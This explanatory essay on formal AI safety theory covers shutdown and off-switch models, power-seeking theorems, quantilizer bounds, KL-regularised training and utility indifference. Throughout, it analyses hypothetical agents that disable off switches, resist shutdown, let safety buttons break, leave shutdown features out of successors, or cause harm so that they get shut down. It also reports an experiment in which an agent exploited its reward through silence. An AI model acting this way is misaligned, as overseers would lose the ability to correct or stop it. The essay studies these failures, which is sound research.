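# Existence Proofs of Safe AI Behaviour and Whether They Count as Much as Proofs of Failure

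## What is an existence proof of safe behaviour, and what does the symmetry argument claim?

An existence proof shows that at least one thing of a stated kind is possible, usually by constructing an example. In AI safety theory, the example is an idealised decision-making machine. A researcher defines a simplified world, places the machine in it, and proves how the machine will behave. Some of these machines defer to people, and others resist them.

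*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a person decides whether to press the off switch. The robot aims to serve the person's preferences but is unsure what they are. If the person decides rationally, the robot never does worse by waiting, so it leaves the switch alone. *The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, considers a machine that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get somebody to press it. Thornley proves that if the machine meets a short list of "innocuous-seeming" conditions and prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press.

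Checking that both proofs are correct teaches us nothing about the systems that companies train and sell, because a proof only establishes what follows from its assumptions. Applying either result to a real system requires a bridging assumption, which is an unproved claim that links the model to the world. For the off-switch robot, it might be that people press off switches for good reasons and that engineers can train a machine to stay unsure of what people want. For Thornley's machine, it might be that trained systems have stable preferences of the sort the conditions describe.

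The researchers themselves are fairly modest about this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model of many messier situations. In a more pessimistic paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) caution that their theorems "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

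### Agents, goals and correction

In this literature, an agent is a system modelled as choosing actions in pursuit of a goal. Calling a system an agent doesn't imply that it has an inner life. Thornley tells readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things to read it as "acts like it wants".

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. The modelled agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is. Suppose a robot's utility is 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and the robot is sure to deliver it unless somebody switches it off on the way, which has a one in ten chance of happening. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.9. Disabling it first has an expected utility of 1, if doing so carries no penalty. So the robot disables the switch, although its utility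 function contains no term for survival. Both off-switch papers quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Instrumental convergence is the general thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

In models that run over many steps, each state the agent passes through has a numerical reward, and utility builds up from these rewards. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. It is optimal for a given set of rewards if no other policy collects more reward on average.

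The coffee robot lacks corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by authorised people without resisting or manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea to the field and set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

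Most theorems cover only part of this. The off-switch game has no broken switches to repair and no successors to build, so it shows only that the robot meets the demand about shutdown. Hudson (2025) calls a goal, rather than an agent, corrigible if it does not incentivise actions that avoid proper goal updates or shutdown. A safety result is therefore a theorem or construction showing that an agent with stated properties behaves safely, in some stated respect, in a model. A failure result is a theorem or construction showing that such an agent behaves unsafely.

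### "There exists", "for most" and "for all"

A lot of confusion in this debate comes from mixing up claims with different logical forms. A single safe advanced agent would disprove the claim "All advanced agents are unsafe." The claim "There exists a safe advanced agent" is much harder to refute. A hundred failed attempts to build one wouldn't refute it, since the next might work, and only a proof that no such agent is possible would. A single example, safe or unsafe, can't settle whether "Most advanced agents are unsafe" is true, and to argue about that claim, one has to say how to count agents.

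An existence claim can also be true but uninteresting. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, which is easy to shut down because it does not represent the possibility that people could switch it off and has no means of stopping them. If that were enough, safe AI would already be known to exist. The interesting claim is that some agent is powerful enough to interfere with its own shutdown and useful enough to pursue other goals competently, and still lets people switch it off. A construction that lacks either the power or the usefulness proves a much weaker claim.

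Safety results, like failure results, can be "for all" claims. The off-switch result is a "for all" claim with conditions, namely that every robot of a certain sort, facing a rational person, has no incentive to disable the switch. It yields a "there exists" claim, and so an existence proof, because at least one robot fits the description. Thornley's theorem, a failure result, likewise covers every agent that meets its conditions. A safe agent does not contradict the theorem but must violate at least one of those conditions, and Thornley recommends going through them one by one to look for one that a useful agent could violate.

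Some failure results are existence claims. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that gets a fixed payoff for shutting down when someone presses a button, and that can sacrifice some payoff to make the press less likely. They prove that the agent will do this if the shutdown payoff is below a certain level. This shows that one design fails when the shutdown payoff is set too low, but it does not rule out other designs.

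The "for most" claims began as informal arguments. Soares and colleagues relied on these when they wrote that an agent has incentives to prevent its own shutdown "for almost any utility function". Turner and colleagues later gave "most" an exact meaning. They take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour one action over another.

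For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards. Being switched off has the highest reward in six of them, and in the other eighteen an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will stay on. An agent that chooses to be switched off is an example of one of the six, and finding it doesn't change how many of the 24 assignments lead an agent to stay on.

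But the count gives equal weight to every way of shuffling the rewards, and designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be likelier than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on why agents might treat human override as a cost, also warns that, under symmetry assumptions, the theorem covers most reward functions but not all.

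Quantifiers can also nest. *Corrigibility Transformation*, the 2026 conference version of Hudson's paper, offers a procedure that turns "nearly any goal" into a corrigible version of itself, so for nearly every goal there exists a corrigible counterpart. That is much stronger than a single example of a safe agent, but it is not an estimate of how many goals are corrigible without the procedure.

### The symmetry argument

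Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, observes that researchers use formal results to argue both sides of the dispute. They use some, including the off-switch game, to argue that shutting down a dangerous AI would not be especially hard, and others, including the power-seeking theorems, to argue that it would. A reader who accepts one set of results and dismisses the other needs to explain why.

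"Symmetry argument" is a convenient name for the reasoning behind that demand. It is not an established term, and no founding paper stands behind it. Put carefully, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety results and failure results are both theorems about idealised agents in simplified models.
2. A theorem of this kind is evidence about real AI only so far as its bridging assumptions are plausible.
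3. The bridging assumptions that safety results need are about as plausible as those that failure results need.
4. Therefore, safety results and failure results of equal formal quality deserve equal weight as evidence about advanced AI.

"Equal formal quality" means that the proofs are valid, the assumptions are explicit, and the models are idealised to a similar degree.

The argument can lead to two conclusions, depending on what one already believes. Someone who accepts the failure theorems as real evidence of danger can "level up" and accept the safety theorems as real evidence that designers can avoid it. Someone who dismisses the safety theorems as toy models can "level down" and give the failure theorems just as little weight. The argument's four steps are compatible with both conclusions, and rule out only treating the failure theorems as real evidence and the safety theorems as toy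 models when they differ only in the direction of the result. Levelling up makes the theorems worth debating, while levelling down is a reason to study trained systems instead.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The premise seems almost undeniable in one case, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a safety result and a failure result in the same game. A robot that is uncertain of its objective leaves its off switch alone when the person is rational, while a robot that is certain of its objective has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational. Anyone who rejects the safety result because the game is too simple should reject the failure result for the same reason. Even here, though, applying the two results to real systems requires different assumptions. The safety result matters if real systems will resemble the uncertain robot, the failure result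 matters if they will resemble the certain one, and the game can't settle which. Whether premise 3 holds more widely has to be checked theorem by theorem.

The published argument closest to this one supports levelling down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the environment that Turner and colleagues use and replaces its single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave. Because Dreamland now offers the most options, the counting that favoured staying switched on favours entering Dreamland instead. Thorstad argues that if counting states is a good guide to behaviour, engineers have an easy fix for the danger. But if a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, then counting was never a good guide, and the original alarm loses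 its support too. The example is narrower than the general symmetry argument because it challenges one theorem with that theorem's own reasoning and doesn't compare two bodies of work.

A looser version of the symmetry argument appears in debates about trained chatbots. The blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* reports a complaint that people interpret the behaviour of Claude, a model made by Anthropic, in a "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose" way. If the model fights attempts to change its values, that is bad news, and if it doesn't, then bad actors can easily corrupt it. The post's author replies that safety researchers had been asking for almost a decade for AI that doesn't fight such attempts, so nobody invented the standard after seeing the result. This answers the charge of changing standards but not the symmetry argument, which concerns theorems and doesn't depend on when people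 set their standards.

### Three claims a theorem might bear on

The claim that proofs of safe behaviour and proofs of failure deserve equal weight is incomplete unless it specifies what they are evidence for. They could be evidence for at least three different claims, and a theorem can be decisive for one and nearly irrelevant to another.

The inevitability claim is that every sufficiently advanced agent will behave unsafely, however people build it. This is the claim that an existence proof can refute, provided the agent in the proof counts as sufficiently advanced, but few careful writers defend it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents an algorithm that does not seek arbitrary power and calls it "an exception to the Instrumental Convergence Thesis". The paper states that thesis as a claim about what happens by default,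 so one exception does not refute it.

The default claim is that developers will get unsafe behaviour unless they take special trouble to avoid it. "For most" theorems seem relevant to this claim if the way they count goals resembles the way training selects them, but they are not enough to establish it. Thorstad separates three claims that statements of instrumental convergence tend to run together: that power would help with many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it to the point of catastrophe. A theorem about usefulness supports only the first. Money, for example, is useful for many of the things Thorstad wants, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law, and so does not rob banks.

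The construction claim is that somebody will build a system that is both safe and useful. Whether that happens depends on engineering and commerce as well as logic. A well-known argument for existential risk, which Thorstad sets out from the work of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, includes the premise that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy. An existence proof can't refute this premise, because the premise is about relative difficulty and both kinds of system may well be possible.

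How much usefulness an agent loses because of a safety property also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that making their robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but, past a point, makes it less valuable to the person it serves. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that goals can be made corrigible "without sacrificing performance", which would remove one reason to prefer the unsafe version. Thornley worries in a footnote that if no one can make a shutdownable agent that is also useful, developers may choose to make useful agents that aren't shutdownable.

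## What does the quantilizer bound guarantee?

A quantilizer gives up some usefulness to limit harm, and its designer sets the tradeoff with a single number. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper*, a post announcing Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market. If the agent's utility function counts only money, and the most profitable plan would crash the market, an agent that maximises expected utility will carry out that plan. The designer could add a term for crashes, but the utility function would still omit other things. A quantilizer is supposed to do limited damage even when nobody knows what its utility function leaves out.

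### Choosing from the top of a trusted range

The designer supplies a utility function, a base distribution and a number q between 0 and 1. The base distribution gives every available action a probability, and the designer has to trust it. It might give each action the probability that a human in the same position would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and works down from the top until it has collected actions with a total base probability of q. It then picks one of these actions at random, with probability proportional to its base probability.

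Suppose a human trader would buy an index fund 50% of the time, large-company shares 30% of the time, options 15% of the time, and stakes in an obscure scheme 5% of the time, and that the utility function ranks these in reverse order, with the scheme on top. A maximiser always picks the scheme. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 chooses between the scheme and the options, which together make up the top 20%, so it picks the scheme a quarter of the time. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the scheme and a third of the options' probability, so the quantilizer is equally likely to pick either. At q = 1 it imitates the trader, and at q = 0.05 or below it always picks the scheme.

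### Deriving the bound

With q = 0.2, the scheme's probability rose from 5% to 25%, a factor of 5, or 1/q. No action's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/q. Carey (2019) sets out the three-step proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer.

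1. An action inside the top fraction has probability D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities in that fraction add up to 1. An action on the boundary gets at most this much, and an action below it gets zero. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm that the utility function omits, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by it gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ D(a)c(a)/q.
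3. Add this up over all the actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden cost, and the right side becomes the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

To apply the bound to a single disaster, let the cost be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't, so that the expected cost is the disaster's probability. If the base distribution causes the disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in ten thousand, and reaches that figure only if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%. A maximiser causes the disaster with certainty if a disastrous action ranks first. If q were one in a million, the bound would rise to 1 and guarantee nothing, so q has to stay well above the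 disaster's base rate.

The second step fails if hidden costs can be negative. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions hide a harm of 100 and the other half hide a benefit of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, so 1/q times the average is also zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half. Carey shows that if hidden benefits are at most B, the guarantee worsens by (1 − q)/q times B. Carey also shows that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or plain maximisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The bound is therefore suited to tasks where an action can be much worse than it looks but not much better.

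### Why no other strategy has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that, for costs like these, the quantilizer is the best available choice when the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base distribution, k. Any rival strategy has an action whose probability it raises by the largest factor, say 500. For all the designer knows, the whole hidden cost falls on that action. The average under the base distribution is still k, but the rival's expected cost is 500k. The expected cost could be even higher if the rival sometimes takes an action that the base distribution never takes, because that action's cost could be enormous without affecting the average.

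A designer who wants a worst case of at most k/q can't let any action become more than 1/q times as likely. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under that restriction by raising the probability of the best action as far as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

This rules out some natural alternatives. If a designer adds a bonus for humanlike behaviour to the utility function, the agent still picks the single action with the best combined score. If there are a million equally likely actions, choosing one makes it a million times as likely as before. Carey notes that the worst case becomes unlimited as the number of actions approaches a continuum.

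Taylor's result is an existence proof, but the bound is a "for all" claim. It holds for every non-negative hidden cost and every utility function, including a badly mistaken one. The off-switch result covers only the disabling of a switch, whereas this one covers harms that nobody has thought of, provided that actions drawn from the base distribution rarely cause them. Unlike MuZero's safety, the bound does not depend on the agent being ignorant, and it holds even if the quantilizer understands its options perfectly.

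### What happens over many choices

The derivation covers a single choice. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes 10,000 choices, each with a one-in-a-million risk of disaster under the base distribution. If the costs add up, the expected total is still at most 100 times the base distribution's total, but both totals grow with the number of choices. Over all 10,000 choices, the base distribution has about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster, and the quantilizer's chance can be as high as 63% if the choices are independent.

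Even the factor of 100 depends on the base distribution remaining safe in the situations that the quantilizer's actions lead to. An ordinary trade might be harmless in an ordinary market but dangerous after a year of trades from the top 1%. Taylor's analysis of repeated games avoids this problem by treating the games as independent.

Harms that need several steps are a bigger problem. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a 1% chance under the base distribution, so that the whole sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may take all three with certainty, because each action may fill the top 1% by itself. Over n steps, a quantilizer can make a sequence up to (1/q)^n times as likely. Even a very mild quantilizer with q = 0.5 can make a ten-step sequence 1,024 times as likely.

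The remedy is to quantilize once, over whole plans or policies. Then no complete sequence becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it would be from a human, however long it is. But this leaves very little room for improvement at each step. If an agent spreads a total factor of 100 evenly over 1,000 steps, it can make its preferred action at each step only about 0.5% more likely than a human would. Otherwise it has to concentrate the whole factor in a few decisive steps. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

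### Where would a safe base distribution come from?

The main bridging assumption is that someone can supply a base distribution that is safe and relevant to the task. Human behaviour is the obvious source, but people cause disasters too. If people cause a harm one time in a hundred, then with q = 0.01 the bound only says that the quantilizer causes it with probability at most 1, which is true of any system. A uniform base distribution, which treats all options alike, doesn't avoid the problem either, because the power-seeking theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extend to quantilizers that use one.

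An agent that accepts any sufficiently good plan might build a maximiser and let it do the work. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution. That may be true for a stock trader, but it's less clear for a software engineer, since engineers write and run optimising programs all the time. If the base distribution includes launching a dangerous one with probability one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it as often as one time in ten.

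The bound also doesn't cover harms that many copies cause together. Suppose about 1,000 of a bank's million customers withdraw all their money on a normal day. The bank copes easily, so each withdrawal has essentially no hidden cost. If every customer used a quantilizer with q = 0.01 to manage their money, withdrawing could become 100 times as likely, and if 100,000 customers did it on the same day, the bank might fail. Every copy would obey its own bound, but the hidden cost was estimated on the assumption that everybody else would behave normally. To cover this case, the designer would need a base distribution over the joint behaviour of all the copies.

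### Is it just a maximiser on a short leash?

Picking one item out of a hundred takes log2(100), or about 6.6, bits of information. Similarly, a quantilizer makes about log2(1/q) bits' worth of choice. One objection to quantilizers is that they therefore do about as well, on any goal, as a maximiser that has to describe its strategy in that many bits, plus or minus a constant. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that restricting its output would make it safe, so by this reasoning they should doubt quantilizers too.

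The argument has two halves, both with q = 2^−n. First, suppose a fixed procedure generates a long list of random draws from the base distribution. Roughly one in every 2^n draws will be in the top fraction q, so a number of about n bits is usually enough to identify one, and the restricted maximiser can do at least as well as that draw. Second, suppose the base distribution gives each n-bit program a probability of about 2^−n. Then the best such program fills the top fraction by itself, so the quantilizer will run it or something equally good.

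The second half of the objection depends on an unusual base distribution in which short programs are common. A human trader's actions aren't distributed that way. There may well be a short program that launches a ruthless optimiser, but no trader is going to type it by accident. So the objection works against quantilizers that sample from the space of all programs, but not against those that sample from actual human behaviour. It matters again when a learned model stands in for the human.

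### How much usefulness does the bound cost?

The limit applies to good actions as well as bad ones. If a human scientist would find a particular cure one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it at most one time in ten million. Lowering q raises this limit, but it also raises the hidden cost the designer must prepare for. If the base distribution has an average hidden cost of 1, going from pure imitation to q = 0.01 raises the worst case from 1 to 100. The guaranteed result improves only if the top 1% of actions beat the average human action by more than 99 units of utility.

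Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's score was a poor substitute for the real aim. In one, a simulated hopping robot was meant to stay up and move forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise this score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than the maximisers on the real aim in all three games.

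The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two games, a driving task and video pinball. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee. Its result is consistent with the theorem, because the trained networks only approximated the quantilizer and saw only samples from the base distribution. But it suggests that meeting the theorem's conditions is a poor predictor of whether quantilization will be worth using.

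More recent theory also supports stopping short of full optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that optimise a fixed reward over outcomes, where the reward only approximates what the designer wants. It gives conditions under which random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true aim. Under the same conditions, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount averts the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. However, knowing that a right amount exists doesn't tell a designer how much to constrain a given system.

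### Penalties that keep a language model near a reference

Many developers of language models have used a method related to quantilization. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to earn a reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they started with. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. To calculate the divergence, one finds how many times more likely each of the new model's outputs is under the new model than under the reference, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

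A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes no action more than 100 times as likely as its base distribution does, so its KL divergence from that distribution is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. Limiting KL divergence to 4.6 nats doesn't guarantee the same cap on each action, because KL divergence is an average over actions. An agent under that limit can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 38% by using the whole allowance on it, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most one in ten thousand.

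The exact solution to the penalised problem is safer than this worst case. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the reward and λ is the penalty strength, then rescales the results to add up to 1. So if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than e^(1/λ) times as likely. When λ is about 0.217, this limit is 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

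However, the factor grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in true reward between training on a faulty reward and training on the correct one also grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty. Averaging several reward models removes their independent errors but not the ones they share.

They also examine best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. This is even closer to quantilization, since no response can become more than N times as likely. In their tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-N came close to the highest reward that any method could achieve at a given KL divergence, while three common training methods fell well short. But at the highest KL divergences, it needed almost 10,000 responses per query.

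A KL penalty also limits the size of a change but not its direction. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training in which an automatic checker rewards some wrong answers. If the KL divergence from the reference model is K, the probability of these wrong answers can rise or fall by at most the square root of K/2 from its value under the reference model. This guarantees a low probability of error only if K and the reference model's own error rate are both small. The guarantee is weak for rare harms, because ruling out a rise in probability of more than one in ten thousand with this inequality would require K to be at most 0.00000002 nats.

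Training also may not reach the exact solution. For each question, that solution multiplies the probabilities of right and wrong answers that earn the same reward by the same factor, so wrong answers make up the same share of accepted answers as they did in the reference. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested whether ordinary training preserves this share. The experiment used a model small enough to let the researchers compute the probability of every answer, and trained it on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one particular wrong answer to each.

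Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. After training, their share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all 64 problems shared the same one. The ten runs averaged in the 16% ranged from 2% to 56%, so the evidence for a rise is not very strong. But at a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the two setups to shared parameters, because rewarding a wrong answer on one problem also makes that answer more likely on the others.

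### When the reference only imitates people

The argument so far assumes that the reference is trustworthy, but a language model's reference is itself trained to imitate human writers. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can undo the protection. If a human would never take some action, a cautious imitator may still give it a small probability because it has too little data to rule it out. A new policy can then take that action occasionally and remain close to the imitator, even though its KL divergence from the human is infinite.

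The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which gives every computable hypothesis about the human's behaviour a prior weight that halves with each extra bit of program length. For any hypothesis that fits the human's record so far, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. The variant needs extra code only to recognise the event, compute the utility function and search for a good policy. If that takes 20 bits, the variant has about a millionth of the original's weight. Past data cannot distinguish the two, because the event has never happened.

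So when the event occurs, an agent can switch to near-optimal pursuit of its reward by adding about 20 bits (14 nats) of KL divergence once, and almost none after that. Cohen and colleagues prove that such a policy exists for every utility function and every unprecedented event, with the added divergence set by the lengths of these short programs. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. If a faulty reward makes near-optimal behaviour dangerous, the limit on KL divergence has to be quite tight to prevent that behaviour.

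A quantilizer built on this imitator would have the same weakness. It would still obey its bound, but 1/q would now multiply the imitator's one in a million instead of the human's zero. The objection about bits succeeds here because the imitator does assign fairly high probability to short programs.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The unmodified model played the student and also served as the reference. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

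The agent learned to say nothing. If the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and an empty reply reliably scored 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget early to establish this pattern, and then needed little more to continue it. It switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour the reference would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. When another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

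The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and a teacher staying silent is not a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues also point out that silence was already a simple behaviour, so the experiment doesn't test their claim that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple. It does show that an agent can use a modest KL budget to push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't weaken the effect.

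A "pessimistic" imitator could fix this in theory. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the human is among the plausible hypotheses, which holds with high probability under the right settings, the imitator never overestimates how likely the human is to take an action. A KL budget measured from the imitator then limits divergence from the human at least as tightly. The quantilizer bound would also hold, since an action that is at most 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the imitator is also at most 1/q times as likely as under the human.

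The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask, though the probability of this falls towards zero over time. A greater obstacle is that nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also expect that, even if someone built one, staying close to human behaviour would limit how far the agent could surpass people.

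## What is proved about agents that are indifferent to being switched off?

Utility indifference changes an agent's utility function so that the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Unlike a quantilizer, which is safer than a maximiser because it optimises less, the agent still optimises at full strength. Armstrong (2010) introduced the idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of an AI that sits on explosives while a person holds the detonator. An ordinary maximiser that planned to turn against people would first take control of the explosives. But if the AI's utility function rated being blown up exactly as highly as succeeding, taking control would only complicate the plan, and it would most likely skip that step. The method requires access to the utility function, but nobody has to understand the AI's goals or define misbehaviour.

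### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, someone presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. There are two utility functions, N for normal operation and S, which rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets N. If someone does, it gets S plus a compensation term:

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

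Here E[N | no press, a] is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a and nobody presses the button. The first part of the formula gives the agent the utility it would lose from a press, and the second part cancels the utility it expects from shutting down. The proof that the agent gains nothing by preventing the press takes three lines.

1. If nobody presses the button, the expected utility of action a is E[N | no press, a].
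2. If someone does, it is E[S | press, a] + f(a), which also equals E[N | no press, a].
3. If the press has probability p, the total is (1 − p) times the first amount plus p times the second. The two are equal, so p drops out.

After a press, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it simply maximises S and shuts down.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from continuing and 0 from being shut down, the button has a 0.5 probability of being pressed, and disabling it reduces the agent's utility by 1. Without compensation, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it disables it, so it disables the button. With compensation, the agent gets 0 + 10 = 10 if the button is pressed. Leaving the button alone then gives 10 whether or not it is pressed, while disabling it still gives 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

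Now suppose the button is wearing out, and repairing it would lower the agent's payoff by 1. The agent lets the button break, because it gets 10 without the repair, even if the button stops working, and 9 with it, whether or not anyone presses the button.

A designer could try to get the same effect by setting the shutdown payoff to 10 by hand, but a fixed payoff only works while the agent's prospects stay the same. Soares and colleagues point out that if the agent won a lottery, it would have a reason to resist shutdown, and if its prospects worsened, a reason to seek it. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) argues that this problem is not so serious, and that an agent with access to its off-button would push it. Compensation is meant to avoid both incentives by adjusting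 as the agent's expectations change.

### What does indifference fail to deliver?

According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a page on an explanatory wiki, the AI should also want to keep the switch working, but the agent in the repair example has no such preference.

The agent also has no incentive to make its successors obey the button. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machinery stop when someone presses the button lowers normal utility by 1, and that machinery which fails to stop lowers utility according to S by 100. If the agent leaves out the stopping feature, its compensation after a press rises by 101, which is 100 to cancel the damage and 1 to match the higher normal utility. Its total utility is therefore 1 higher even when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the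 agent will leave out the feature however small the gain in normal utility and however large the damage.

The proof of this failure result is a single line that cites the safety result. The agent's choices depend only on normal utility, so it won't give anything up to change the probability that the button is pressed or to make shutdown go well. As with the two results about the off-switch game, either both theorems hold or neither does.

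A second failure comes from the words "no press" in the formula. Before the press, the agent ranks actions as if it were certain that nobody will press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then "no press" implies heads, and the expected utility is 10. So it builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads more likely. By the same reasoning, an agent might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any bad news, so that people would press the button.

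Armstrong's original proposal recommends tying the compensation to something like a quantum measurement, so that the event's probability stays constant. An agent couldn't make such an event depend on a coin. But a shutdown button is useful because people press it in response to what they see, so the probability of a press has to depend on what happens.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of computing the expectation might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about successors, because compensating the agent for damage it would do after a press seemed central to the method. They concluded in 2015 that the shutdown problem was still unsolved.

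### Agents that learn while people interrupt them

The agent in the button model knows all the probabilities from the start. A reinforcement learning agent has to learn from the rewards it receives, and interruptions can distort what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

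Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. To the agent, it looks as if it had decided to act differently for a while. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the policy it follows when left alone approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions.

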